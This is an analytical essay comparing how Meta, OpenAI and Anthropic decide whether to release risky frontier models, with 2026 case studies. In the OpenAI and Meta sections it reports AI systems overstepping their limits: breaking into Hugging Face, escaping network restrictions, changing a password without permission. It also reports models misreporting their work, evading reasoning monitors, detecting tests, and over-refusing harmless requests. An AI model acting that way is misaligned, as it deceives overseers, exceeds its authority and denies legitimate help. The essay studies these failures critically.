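Under version 2, a model is high-risk if it could substantially contribute to "any threat scenario", so one dangerous result should be enough. But Meta also says that it establishes a model's baseline risk, the risk before safeguards, by aggregating assessments across many scenarios and outcomes. The two statements conflict if aggregating means averaging. Suppose Meta scored a model's contribution to each of version 2's 12 scenarios from 0 to 10 and set the limit at 5. A model that scored 9 on one biological scenario and 1 on each of the other eleven would fail on its worst score but pass on its average, which is below 2.

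In practice, Meta seems to rate a model by its worst domain. The *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* (April 2026) covers the language model behind the Meta AI assistant. Meta judged from the whole set of chemical and biological tests whether the model could contribute to one or more scenarios. It then rated the model high, even though its ratings for cyberattacks and loss of control were lower. Meta combined evidence within a domain but did not let a good result in one domain offset a bad one in another.

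Version 2 therefore amounts to a conditional veto on each scenario. Meta notes that final deployment decisions for models at the moderate level "may also consider additional factors" outside the framework. Because these models have already passed, the note allows Meta to withhold one for other reasons, but not to release a model that failed.

In 2025, Meta gave benefits a clearer role, saying it would consider both risks and benefits when deciding how to develop and release models below the critical level. Because Meta also ruled out releasing high-risk models, benefits mattered mainly for moderate-risk ones. The result was a hybrid of a veto and net balancing. Meta's *Our Approach to Frontier AI*, which announced the framework, called for "a balanced approach to risk assessment" and described open-sourcing AI as "not optional" for American leadership.

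Version 2 drops the commitment to weigh benefits below the critical level. It keeps a general section in which Meta explains that considering benefits helps it find safeguards that reduce risk while keeping a model useful. This gives Meta a reason to choose one safeguard over another, but doesn't permit it to exceed a limit. For models with strong cyber abilities, Meta also promises to study how much they would help defenders compared with attackers, and to consider giving defenders special access. Meta does not say whether a net gain for defenders could lower a model's rating.

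Two executives, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk, assign the level. One passage allows either of them to approve deployment, while another requires the Chief AI Officer's approval. The Chief AI Officer, Alexandr Wang, also leads the development of Meta's models, according to The Indian Express' *Inside Mark Zuckerberg’s decision to pull the trigger on Meta’s AI agent*. He therefore judges the safety of models he is responsible for producing. Meta's board oversees compliance and employees can report breaches confidentially, but nobody outside the company has to agree to a release.

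### Muse Spark and its safeguards

Muse Spark scored well above human experts on tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. Meta rated the model's risk as high because it could not rule out that the model would help an attacker, though it did not claim to have shown that it would. This means Meta compared the high end of its risk estimate with the limit.

Meta then added safeguards. The assistant refuses dangerous requests, and other systems detect persistent misuse and track users' activity over long periods. Meta judged the remaining risk to be moderate or lower and gave this as its reason for release. The assistant refused or safely answered 98.0% of the hazardous prompts in the BioTIER test, compared with 95.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 75.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The comparison favours Meta because Meta tested its own finished product but reached its rivals'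 models through interfaces that may lack the safeguards of their consumer products.

The strictness of the veto depends on the test that a safeguard has to pass. In version 2, Meta's example of an acceptable result on BioTIER is at least 80% safe responses normally and at least 40% when users try typical methods of getting round the safeguards. A model could meet the 40% requirement and still give unsafe answers to most of the dangerous requests that used these methods.

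Muse Spark also came close to one of Meta's limits for loss of control. Meta gives 50% as an example limit for harmful actions on a test called Agentic Misalignment, and the limit applies once a model reaches certain abilities. Muse Spark scored 47.7%, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero. Meta does not explain how it arrived at 50%.

Some of the results may be less reliable than they look. Apollo Research, an outside testing organisation, found that Muse Spark detected tests more often than any model it had examined before. A model that detects a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. In a follow-up, Meta found that this awareness had affected behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations. None of the three concerned dangerous capabilities or the decision to launch.

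The safeguards also cause more refusals of legitimate requests. The model alone refused 11.0% of harmless cybersecurity requests, while the assistant in its faster mode refused 30.3%. A conditional veto can therefore reduce a model's benefits even when it doesn't block the release.

Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* covers a successor that reasons for longer and coordinates several agents. Meta concluded that these additions did not change the risk levels.

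### Publishing the weights

In August 2026, Meta published the weights of Muse Glimmer, a much smaller model that it had distilled from (trained to imitate) Muse Spark. According to Meta's model card, which Unsloth's *Muse Glimmer 30B* reproduces, Muse Glimmer falls outside the framework's definition of "Frontier AI" because it is generally less capable than Muse Spark, so the framework's limits did not apply to it.

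This exemption could let Meta release a dangerous model. Muse Spark was high-risk before safeguards, and a slightly weaker model might be too. If Meta published that model's weights, the model would lose the safeguards that made Muse Spark acceptable.

Meta tested Muse Glimmer for chemical and biological risk anyway, "as a matter of prudence", and rated the risk moderate or lower. Meta inferred the same rating for cyberattacks and loss of control from Muse Spark's results. On a test of practical virology, Muse Glimmer scored 37.0%, compared with 49.7% for Muse Spark and 48.0% for Kimi K3, a larger open-weight model. The gap was much smaller on a test of conceptual biology knowledge, where the three scored 86.5%, 88.4% and 89.1%, respectively.

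Meta reasoned that Muse Glimmer was unlikely to enable new threats because it was about as capable as other models of its size and weaker than larger open ones. This is an argument from marginal risk, but Meta's other evidence does not depend on what rivals have released. The company tested the model on the obstacles that usually stop real attackers, and again rated the risk moderate or lower.

For open-weight releases of frontier models, version 2 commits Meta to training the model further in the dangerous domain, to find out how capable a hostile user could make it. The exemption freed Meta from doing this for Muse Glimmer, and the model card reports no such training.

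In October 2026, Meta published the weights of a far larger model, Muse Spark Open. Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance with its new Muse Spark* reports that Meta gave the model extra safety training. Meta also said the model had passed release criteria based on a "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework", which has a different name from version 2. Arab 48's *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (2026) adds that the model is based on Muse Spark 1.2 and that Meta kept its more powerful Muse Wonder models closed.

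This release is harder to justify than Muse Glimmer's. Meta had brought the original Muse Spark down from high risk with safeguards that ran on its own servers. It had also left malicious retraining out of that assessment because it assumed users would not have the weights. Extra safety training would meet the standard in version 2 only if it withstood users who retrain the model, and RAND's team found such safeguards easy and cheap to remove from the open models it tested. Neither Mint nor Arab 48 reports a test of whether Muse Spark Open's safeguards are harder to remove.

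### The delayed Muse agent

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has cited a different decision, to delay Muse, as an example of the company's caution. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that he said Meta had postponed it by several months. Muse is a personal agent that can use someone's email, calendar and payment apps on their behalf, although the article calls it a model.

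According to NDTV's *Mata's New AI Agent Can Access Others Apps To Send Emails*, Meta held the agent back in April 2026 to make it more secure. Vishal Shah, Meta's vice president of AI products, said this work had allowed it to "cross the threshold" and meet minimum requirements for safety, security, privacy and performance. In internal tests, employees had reported problems such as the agent bypassing its restrictions and exposing someone's private photos. These harms fall far short of what Meta defines as catastrophic, so the delay shows how other factors can hold back a product that the framework would allow.

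Accounts differ on why the delay ended. The Indian Express cites three people with knowledge of an August meeting at which Zuckerberg said Muse was ready for release despite the risks. They said he feared losing ground to Instinct, a start-up with a similar agent. Two of them said Wang and another executive knew of a recent test in which Muse had changed a user's password without permission. A Meta spokesperson denied that pressure from Instinct had led Zuckerberg to push for the release, and said the company had delayed Muse "to make sure we got this right".

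Meta launched the agent on 8 September. In November, Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026) described internal posts in which employees worried that Muse was mixing up conversations between accounts and exposing private data. If the anonymous report of the August meeting is accurate, competition influenced Meta's judgment of whether the agent was ready. The later problems do not prove this, because Shah had said at the launch that nobody could promise there would be no mistakes.

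## OpenAI: a model released above the highest threshold and a model withheld

In September 2026, OpenAI released a model that it had placed at the highest danger level in its safety rules. The rules allowed release once OpenAI judged its safeguards good enough. Later that month, OpenAI withheld another model because of its behavior in tests, but it has not named a rule that required it to wait.

### What the framework requires

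OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers abilities that could lead to severe harm, meaning thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI tracks an ability only if it meets five criteria. Four resemble Meta's, and OpenAI credits Meta's framework as an influence. The fifth is that OpenAI can measure the ability. Three areas currently qualify, and each has two capability thresholds.

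| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | The model gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools of 2021. | The model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can make a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention. |
| Cybersecurity | The model removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. | The model finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human intervention, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal. |
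| AI self-improvement | The model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. | The model can fully automate AI research. |

OpenAI determines a model's level by testing a version that almost never refuses requests, which approximates what a capable attacker could get out of the model. If OpenAI plans to publish the weights, it should also retrain the model for the test, as it did with gpt-oss. The scores alone do not decide the level, because the assessors also judge how reliable the tests are.

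Before OpenAI deploys a model at the High level, the model needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and OpenAI must protect it against theft during development. At the Critical level, the safeguards must also be in place during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release the model. OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

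Both levels therefore work as conditional vetoes. They apply to each area separately, so a safe result in biology can't make up for a dangerous one in cybersecurity. The rule for self-improvement is less clear. In OpenAI's table of thresholds, the High level in that area requires only security controls, but the main text requires sufficient safeguards before deployment for any model at that level.

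OpenAI gives no figure for how small the remaining risk must be. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice" for the safeguards against misuse. The Safety Advisory Group, a body of OpenAI leaders, makes the judgment. Its list of factors includes the model's abilities, the threat model, the safeguards and the risk that other companies' models already pose, but not the model's benefits. The group should keep its demands "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible", so it can prefer a less disruptive safeguard, but only if that safeguard reduces the risk enough.

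The group can only recommend. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, appoints its members for one-year terms, makes the final decision, and can do so without the group. A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. The chief executive's tasks include "accepting any residual risks", and OpenAI does not say whether this covers a risk that the group considers too high. If it does, the chief executive can override the veto unless the board reverses the decision.

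### The competitor clause

The framework also allows OpenAI to change its requirements if another developer releases a model at the High or Critical level without comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasons that such a release could raise the risk to the world and limit what its own safeguards can achieve. Once it has rigorously confirmed the release, it may adjust the safeguards it requires in that area, on three conditions:

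- OpenAI judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It acknowledges the change publicly.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

Suppose a rival published the weights of the model in the invented example, while OpenAI hosted an equally capable model with safeguards that removed 90% of the added biological risk. If OpenAI weakened its safeguards so that they removed only half of that risk, the chance of an attack might barely change, because attackers could already use the rival's model without safeguards. OpenAI would still be more protective than its rival, so it could meet all three conditions.

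The third condition prevents one kind of race. If two companies both followed the clause, the less careful one could not cite the other's conduct to justify relaxing its safeguards, because it would have to remain more protective than the other. But a single rival with no safeguards lowers the minimum protection required of everyone else almost to zero.

OpenAI compares a model's biological abilities with a fixed baseline, the tools of 2021, so progress by rivals cannot lower the model's rating. It could at Meta, whose comparison includes existing AI models. But OpenAI's clause lets a rival's release reduce the safeguards that a rating requires. A rival's release may have this effect even when OpenAI does not invoke the clause, because the advisory group already considers other companies' models when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI does not have to announce how much weight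 those models received.

### GPT-6 Astra reaches the Critical level

The framework's highest level, Critical, first became relevant on 7 August 2026. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reported that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model still in development. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls and began monitoring all uses of the model as an agent.

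OpenAI was already tightening its controls because its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned run and much of the work on Astra were still on hold. OpenAI also said it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework. Constantin (2026) described this as a rewrite in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

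OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. In expert-led tests, Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and turned them into an attack that ran commands on the host computer. The commentary on the framework had said that this threshold sounded "extremely high", but Astra met it less than 17 months after OpenAI published it.

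In the same announcement, OpenAI concluded that its safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk. In tests that used tricks to get forbidden cyber assistance, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. OpenAI also built a test based on the attack on Hugging Face, to see whether a model given a very hard task would attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of runs without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. Other systems monitor for misuse and can stop the model while it is working.

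These results show that Astra is safer than GPT-5.6 Sol in the situations OpenAI tested, but not that the remaining risk is low enough for a model with much greater abilities. Astra failed to refuse 8.5% of the forbidden requests. The outcome in those cases depends on the other systems, and OpenAI gave no comparable figure for how many of the requests those systems would catch.

Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute found in simulations that Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software it relies on. This finding conflicts with OpenAI's description of Astra as its "most aligned model to date". Unauthorised action by the model was also one of the two dangers the safeguards had to contain.

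OpenAI began the rollout on 3 September, the date of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The company limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers and planned to widen access for defenders later through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

### Whether the threshold worked as a veto

The Critical threshold did not block the release. OpenAI announced on the same day that Astra had crossed it and that the safeguards were sufficient. The threshold did lead to safeguards and a delay, which burdened OpenAI. The company paused research, sold a more restricted product, and estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

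It is less clear whether OpenAI followed its own rule on halting development. The framework calls for extra safeguards once OpenAI forecasts that a model will reach the Critical level, so the requirement most naturally applies from 7 August. Some training of Astra continued after that date. OpenAI could reply that it had specified stricter controls by then and stopped whatever did not meet them. But if that is enough, the company can write the Critical standard after a model has come close to needing it, much as Meta could add conditions after a model had failed.

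In version 2 of the framework, dated April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the document before any model reached the Critical level. No update seems to have appeared in time. When OpenAI announced Astra's rating, it still linked to the April 2025 version, which describes safeguards in detail for the High level but not for the Critical level. OpenAI instead set out the requirements for a Critical cyber model in the announcement that cleared Astra for release.

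OpenAI often spoke about benefits to defenders. In August it argued that advanced models should help them find and fix flaws before attackers do, and in September it called this a central part of its safety approach. Some of this benefit is a reduction in cyber risk, but OpenAI did not argue that helping defenders justified accepting more risk. At launch it restricted defenders' access and conceded that the safeguards would cause more friction than it ultimately wanted. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) notes that the safeguards could also interrupt work unrelated to cybersecurity. Benefits thus influenced who received which functions, but the stated test for release remained whether the safeguards had reduced the risk enough.

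### GPT-6.1 Astra falls short

OpenAI planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but had dropped the plan by 28 September. According to Mint's summary of a Wall Street Journal interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, the model sometimes continued without asking permission in tests, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and gave false accounts of what it had done. It was less inclined to give up on difficult tasks, but Jain said it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and reporting its actions. According to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, she also said that it had done worse than its predecessor in two unidentified safety evaluations.

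OpenAI appears to have withheld the model because of failures in a single domain. All the reported problems concern alignment, which is whether a model does what people intend, and none of the accounts mentions a failed test in biology or any other area. The model's greater persistence was not enough to get it released. This looks like a veto, but net balancing could have led to the same decision if OpenAI thought the likely harm outweighed a modest improvement. OpenAI has not published the model's scores or the standard it had to meet, so outsiders can't tell whether the company would have released a much more useful model with the same faults.

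The framework did not clearly require the decision. It has no threshold for alignment and treats a model's tendency to deceive people or undermine safeguards as a subject for research. It could still block a release indirectly, because a model at the High or Critical level in a tracked area also needs safeguards against its own harmful actions. This requirement probably applied to GPT-6.1 Astra because it was the successor to a Critical model. OpenAI can meet the requirement by showing that the model follows instructions and rarely deceives, which would have been difficult in this case. But it can also do so by monitoring the model or limiting the tools it can use, so failed alignment tests do not automatically block a release.

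OpenAI's public explanations do not mention this route. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the model did not stay within scope as well as the company wanted. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) stated that the company had needed more time to meet its "safety standards". The most likely explanation is that OpenAI used its discretion and was stricter than its published rules required.

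OpenAI also gave up fairly little by withholding the model. It already had GPT-6 Astra on the market, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks after the cancellation became public. A company gives up much less by skipping one update than by withholding its first model of a new generation, so the episode is weak evidence of what OpenAI would do if it had more to lose by waiting.

The later release also makes it harder to tell what standard OpenAI applied. According to the system card, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work, and in some tests it was better at evading systems that monitor its reasoning. Honest reporting was among the areas where GPT-6.1 Astra had fallen short. So OpenAI can't have had a rule that any decline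 from the previous model blocks release. The decline may have been smaller this time, or OpenAI may have trusted its other safeguards more.

thezvi argues that even equal scores may mean lost ground, because newer models face harder challenges and recognise more often that someone is testing them. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of such awareness than GPT-6 Astra. It was also the first model OpenAI released at the High level for self-improvement, in addition to its Critical rating for cybersecurity and High rating for biology.

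### New controls and doubts about the next models

OpenAI does not appear to have published the new framework it announced in August. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, it wrote that developers should have to document the safety of a frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it, and that it was still working on a framework for this. It revised its Model Spec in October, but that document does not replace the rules on release. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* describes it as a guide to how models should behave.

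OpenAI has changed its practice more than its published rules. It now trains frontier models without live internet access and requires safety reviews before employees can use a research model and again before customers can. OpenAI says only that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions. On 20 September, a model in training got around its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. This pause was closer to the halt described in the framework than anything OpenAI did for Astra in August, but OpenAI was responding to an incident rather than a capability rating.

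Some employees doubt that such measures will be enough. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources who say that many people at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies' most powerful unreleased models can be released safely. The companies and outside researchers are debating whether to keep future models for internal use or to stop training new ones. Some staff fear that executives will put profits first, and the chief executive's power over release decisions makes that fear easier to understand.

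The sources are anonymous, and Mills does not identify the models or the tests they failed. There are enough sources that the concern is hard to dismiss as the view of a few individuals, but their number doesn't show how widely staff share it. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) adds that neither company has announced a general halt to releases and that the models under debate are separate from GPT-6.2. OpenAI told Mills that its new safety requirements could slow future releases.

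As an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The models that attacked Hugging Face were unreleased, so a veto on release would not have prevented the attack. OpenAI's rule for the Critical level suits this risk better because it applies during development, whether or not the company plans a release. But its effect depends on the Critical safeguards, which OpenAI has not yet written into the framework.

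## Anthropic: from a fixed pause rule to an overall risk judgment

Anthropic's safety policy used to require the company to stop deploying or training a model that had reached a dangerous level of ability if the safeguards it called for were missing. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced most of that rule with regular reports in which it explains whether it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. Its current policy is closer to net balancing than Meta's or OpenAI's.

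### The old rule

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) was the last version with the old rule. It matched capability thresholds to sets of safeguards called AI Safety Level (ASL) standards, numbered by strictness. A model reached the main weapons threshold if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them. Anthropic measured this help against a fixed baseline, the online resources of 2023. A model at this threshold needed ASL-3 safeguards against misuse and theft of its weights. Anthropic expected a higher threshold, substantial help to state weapons programmes, to require ASL-4 safeguards, but it never defined those safeguards.

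The rule worked in three steps:

1. Anthropic tested the model. If it could not show that the model was well below a threshold, it would act as though the model had crossed it.
2. Anthropic then had to show that its safeguards met the required standard. For misuse, this meant showing that realistic attackers were highly unlikely to get dangerous help consistently.
3. If it could not show this, it would restrict the model. It could use interim measures that gave the same assurance, such as switching users to a weaker model for a dangerous subject. If those failed, it would withdraw the model, or delete weights it could not secure. It would also pause the training of equally capable models until ASL-3 security was in place.

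This rule was a conditional veto that applied to each domain separately. Anthropic could not cite a model's benefits as a reason to skip a safeguard at any step. The rule was weaker for training than for deployment, because Anthropic could resume training once it had secured the weights, even if its safeguards against misuse were not ready. The rule came close to an outright veto on open weights, because Anthropic thought it might be "difficult or impossible" for a model to pass the misuse test if users could remove its safeguards by retraining it.

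Like HSE, Anthropic took benefits into account when it chose the limits. It wrote that it had weighed the risks and benefits of developing frontier models when it designed the standards. It justified the main weapons threshold partly by saying that it saw no clear reason to expect defences to improve enough to offset the danger. It set no threshold for cyberattacks and noted that the same abilities might help defenders enough to make stricter safeguards unnecessary.

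Under an exception in a footnote, Anthropic might lower the required safeguards if a rival had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection and in a way that seriously endangered the world. It reasoned that its own models would then add little risk. If it did so, it would also acknowledge the overall risk from AI and press the American government to regulate. According to Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the original 2023 policy had allowed this only in an "extreme emergency", and Anthropic broadened the exception in the second version. The exception was looser than OpenAI's competitor clause because Anthropic did not promise to stay more protective than the rival.

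In practice, the rule led Anthropic to add safeguards rather than withhold a model. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 and says the policy pushed it to build more accurate filters for dangerous content at a reasonable cost (Anthropic, 2026). But The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters did not run on contractors' conversations until April 2026. The old policy let Anthropic reduce safeguards for trusted users if other controls gave equivalent assurance, so this was not necessarily a breach. Still, part of the traffic lacked a safeguard that justified the release for eleven months.

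### What Anthropic promises alone

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what its rivals do from what the company thinks the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risks low. The table follows the wording of *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), from July. Anthropic's system cards call the two weapons thresholds CB-1 and CB-2.

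| Threshold | What Anthropic will do alone | What it recommends for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| **CB-1:** significant help for people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep ASL-3 protections or better | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| **CB-2:** replacing the scarce experts needed to develop novel chemical or biological weapons | Apply protections at least as strong to more kinds of use, and advise policymakers on specific threats | The same argument for well-resourced attackers, probably with security against theft by states |
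| **Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings** | Report the systems' abilities and behaviour, the monitoring and the risk | A strong argument that AI systems will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
| **Automated research** | Research stronger security, monitor all AI development, and publish findings for outside review | A strong argument that users, insiders and the AI systems themselves are all unlikely to cause a catastrophe |

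Anthropic expects to meet the industry standard for CB-1 on its own. For CB-2, it commits only to the level of protection it designed for less capable attackers, although it recommends that the industry be able to withstand well-resourced ones. Anthropic could therefore release a model above CB-2 without meeting the standard it considers adequate, as long as it discussed the gap in its next report.

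Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic did not weaken any safeguard already in place. It changed the starting point for future ones. Under the old policy, Anthropic started from a high level of protection and could lower it if rivals did less. It now starts from a lower level and commits to more only if rivals do more or Anthropic has a clear lead.

Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals that it does not treat as hard commitments. One goal was to find ways around its own weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which rewards outsiders for finding weaknesses. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that Anthropic met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early. Such goals may lead to real improvements, but Anthropic sets them and judges whether it has met them, and missing one does not block a release.

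### How benefits and rivals count

Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. For each kind of threat, it estimates the residual risk and discusses whether its models have crossed a threshold and whether the company meets the industry standard. It then assesses the overall risk and explains whether and why the benefits justify it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, approve the report and make the final decision on any release that depends on it.

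This amounts to net balancing, but Anthropic gives no weights for different risks and sets no level of risk at which it must refuse release. The promise to keep ASL-3 protections could still act as a conditional veto, which would make the policy a hybrid. However, Williams and Freund consider it unclear whether Anthropic would pause if it could not keep its unilateral promises.

Anthropic counts benefits beyond what a model does for its users. One Risk Report has a section on the benefits of Anthropic operating as a frontier company, such as making safer practices feasible and informing the world about AI. These benefits may be real, but they don't belong to any particular model, so Anthropic could count them in favour of almost any release that helps it stay at the frontier. In the invented example, publishing the weights had a balance of −3,300 lives a year if an attack would kill 100 million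 people. A developer that credited its influence on the industry with saving 4,000 lives a year could publish the same model with a positive balance, and nobody could easily check that estimate.

Anthropic may also use its rivals' conduct to help justify a release, by arguing that its own models add little to the risk that rivals' models already pose. If it uses this argument when the risk from the whole industry is high, it must also describe how its models and safeguards compare with its rivals', the benefits of continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

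If the marginal risk argument plays "a major role" in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that oversees the company's mission, must explicitly approve the report. Williams and Freund say this approval is needed whenever a decision rests partly on marginal risk, but under version 3.4 a partial role requires only the extra analysis. Whether this approval is required therefore depends on the line between "partly" and "a major role." The Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the policy's wording and, when the board and the Trust don't have to approve the report, approves it with the chief executive.

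Anthropic promises to say when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if its marginal risk is small. If it keeps this promise, readers can at least see the total risk rising, but Anthropic does not promise to stop at any particular level of total risk.

### When Anthropic would still delay

Anthropic still commits to delaying development and deployment in two situations. Both require a "highly capable" model, which means one that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research:

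- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will delay until it has a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument for safety. It will delay until it matches or exceeds their overall reduction of risk.

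The threshold is high. Under version 3.4, it is met if a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, probably because AI is doing much of the research. For example, if training normally becomes nine times more effective in a year, at double the rate it would become 81 times more effective. In July, Anthropic clarified that the overall rate has to rise, so this second condition would not be met if AI made research much faster but other obstacles slowed progress by the same amount.

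These conditions don't commit Anthropic to a delay in the most awkward case, when a close competitor has weak safeguards. They don't commit it to a delay for biological danger either, so a model that could not yet automate research could cross CB-2 without triggering one. Pausing in other cases is left to Anthropic's discretion. It says it would "strongly consider" doing so, and in April it added a reminder that it remains free to pause.

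### Why Anthropic changed the rule

Anthropic's main reason for the change is that no company can control the total risk alone. It argues that if it paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged in February that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

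Anthropic also found the thresholds more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the tests did not show that the risk was high, and by the time a long laboratory trial had finished, more powerful models were available. Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but such uncertain evidence persuaded few of them.

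This ambiguity is a poor reason for dropping the pause rule itself. If Anthropic was unsure whether a model had crossed the threshold, the old policy was already to treat it as if it had, and Anthropic had followed that procedure successfully. Ambiguity made the thresholds less useful for persuading others, but Anthropic could still use them to decide when to add safeguards.

A better reason is that Anthropic might have been unable to build the safeguards required at later thresholds. Anthropic cites a RAND report that found security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. A conditional veto becomes an outright veto if nobody can meet its conditions. Anthropic could have made the higher standards easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

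Whether Anthropic should then have accepted an outright veto depends on what a pause would achieve. The company assumes its rivals would carry on and the world would lose a careful developer. Williams and Freund agree the collective problem is real, but note that a pause would also have credibly signaled danger and might have prompted others to act. There is little evidence on which effect would be larger, because no leading company has stopped for long while its rivals continued.

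According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic also changed the rule because it gave the company an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold. This mattered because deciding whether a model had crossed one could require subjective judgment. On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, which was then a threshold, but added that ruling this out was becoming difficult and required more subjective judgments than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy dropped that threshold and kept only the higher one, for a dramatic acceleration of research. The new policy reduces the incentive by giving a crossing less serious consequences, but does not remove it, since the only firm commitments to delay still depend on Anthropic declaring a model highly capable.

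### The broken promise

Anthropic had described the old policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi argues that people relied on this promise and that breaking it made trust and coordination harder between companies and with governments. He gives Anthropic credit for announcing the change before it had to act on it, but doesn't think that honesty makes up for the harm.

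One reply is that the promise was never absolute, because of the footnote about rivals. Williams and Freund make this point but add that Anthropic gave the impression of a binding commitment and did not correct people who understood it that way. The footnote's conditions also weaken the reply, since it applied only if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, a threshold without equivalent safeguards and so endangered the world. By Anthropic's own account, rivals had not yet put it in the position it feared, so it changed the rule in anticipation of a problem that the old exception was meant to handle.

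Anthropic's better defence is that it always reserved the right to revise the policy, with the board's approval, so people who relied on the promise should have known that it could change. But a limit gives others little assurance if the company can remove it when it expects the limit to become burdensome, and this is also true of the new policy.

Williams and Freund also consider two ways Anthropic could have kept the rule. It could have paused and fallen behind, or it could have used the exception, which would have given it a reason to understate its marginal risk. They think it was better to drop the commitment openly than to keep one that Anthropic would not follow. They were never confident that Anthropic would pause, and they value the new reports. But Anthropic had other choices, including two that Williams and Freund suggest. It could have required the board to approve every deployment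 above a certain level of capability, or promised minimum spending on its safety goals. Neither would have forced it to stop while rivals continued.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, soon after adopting the new policy, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public. It gave access to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, which it later extended to about 150 more.

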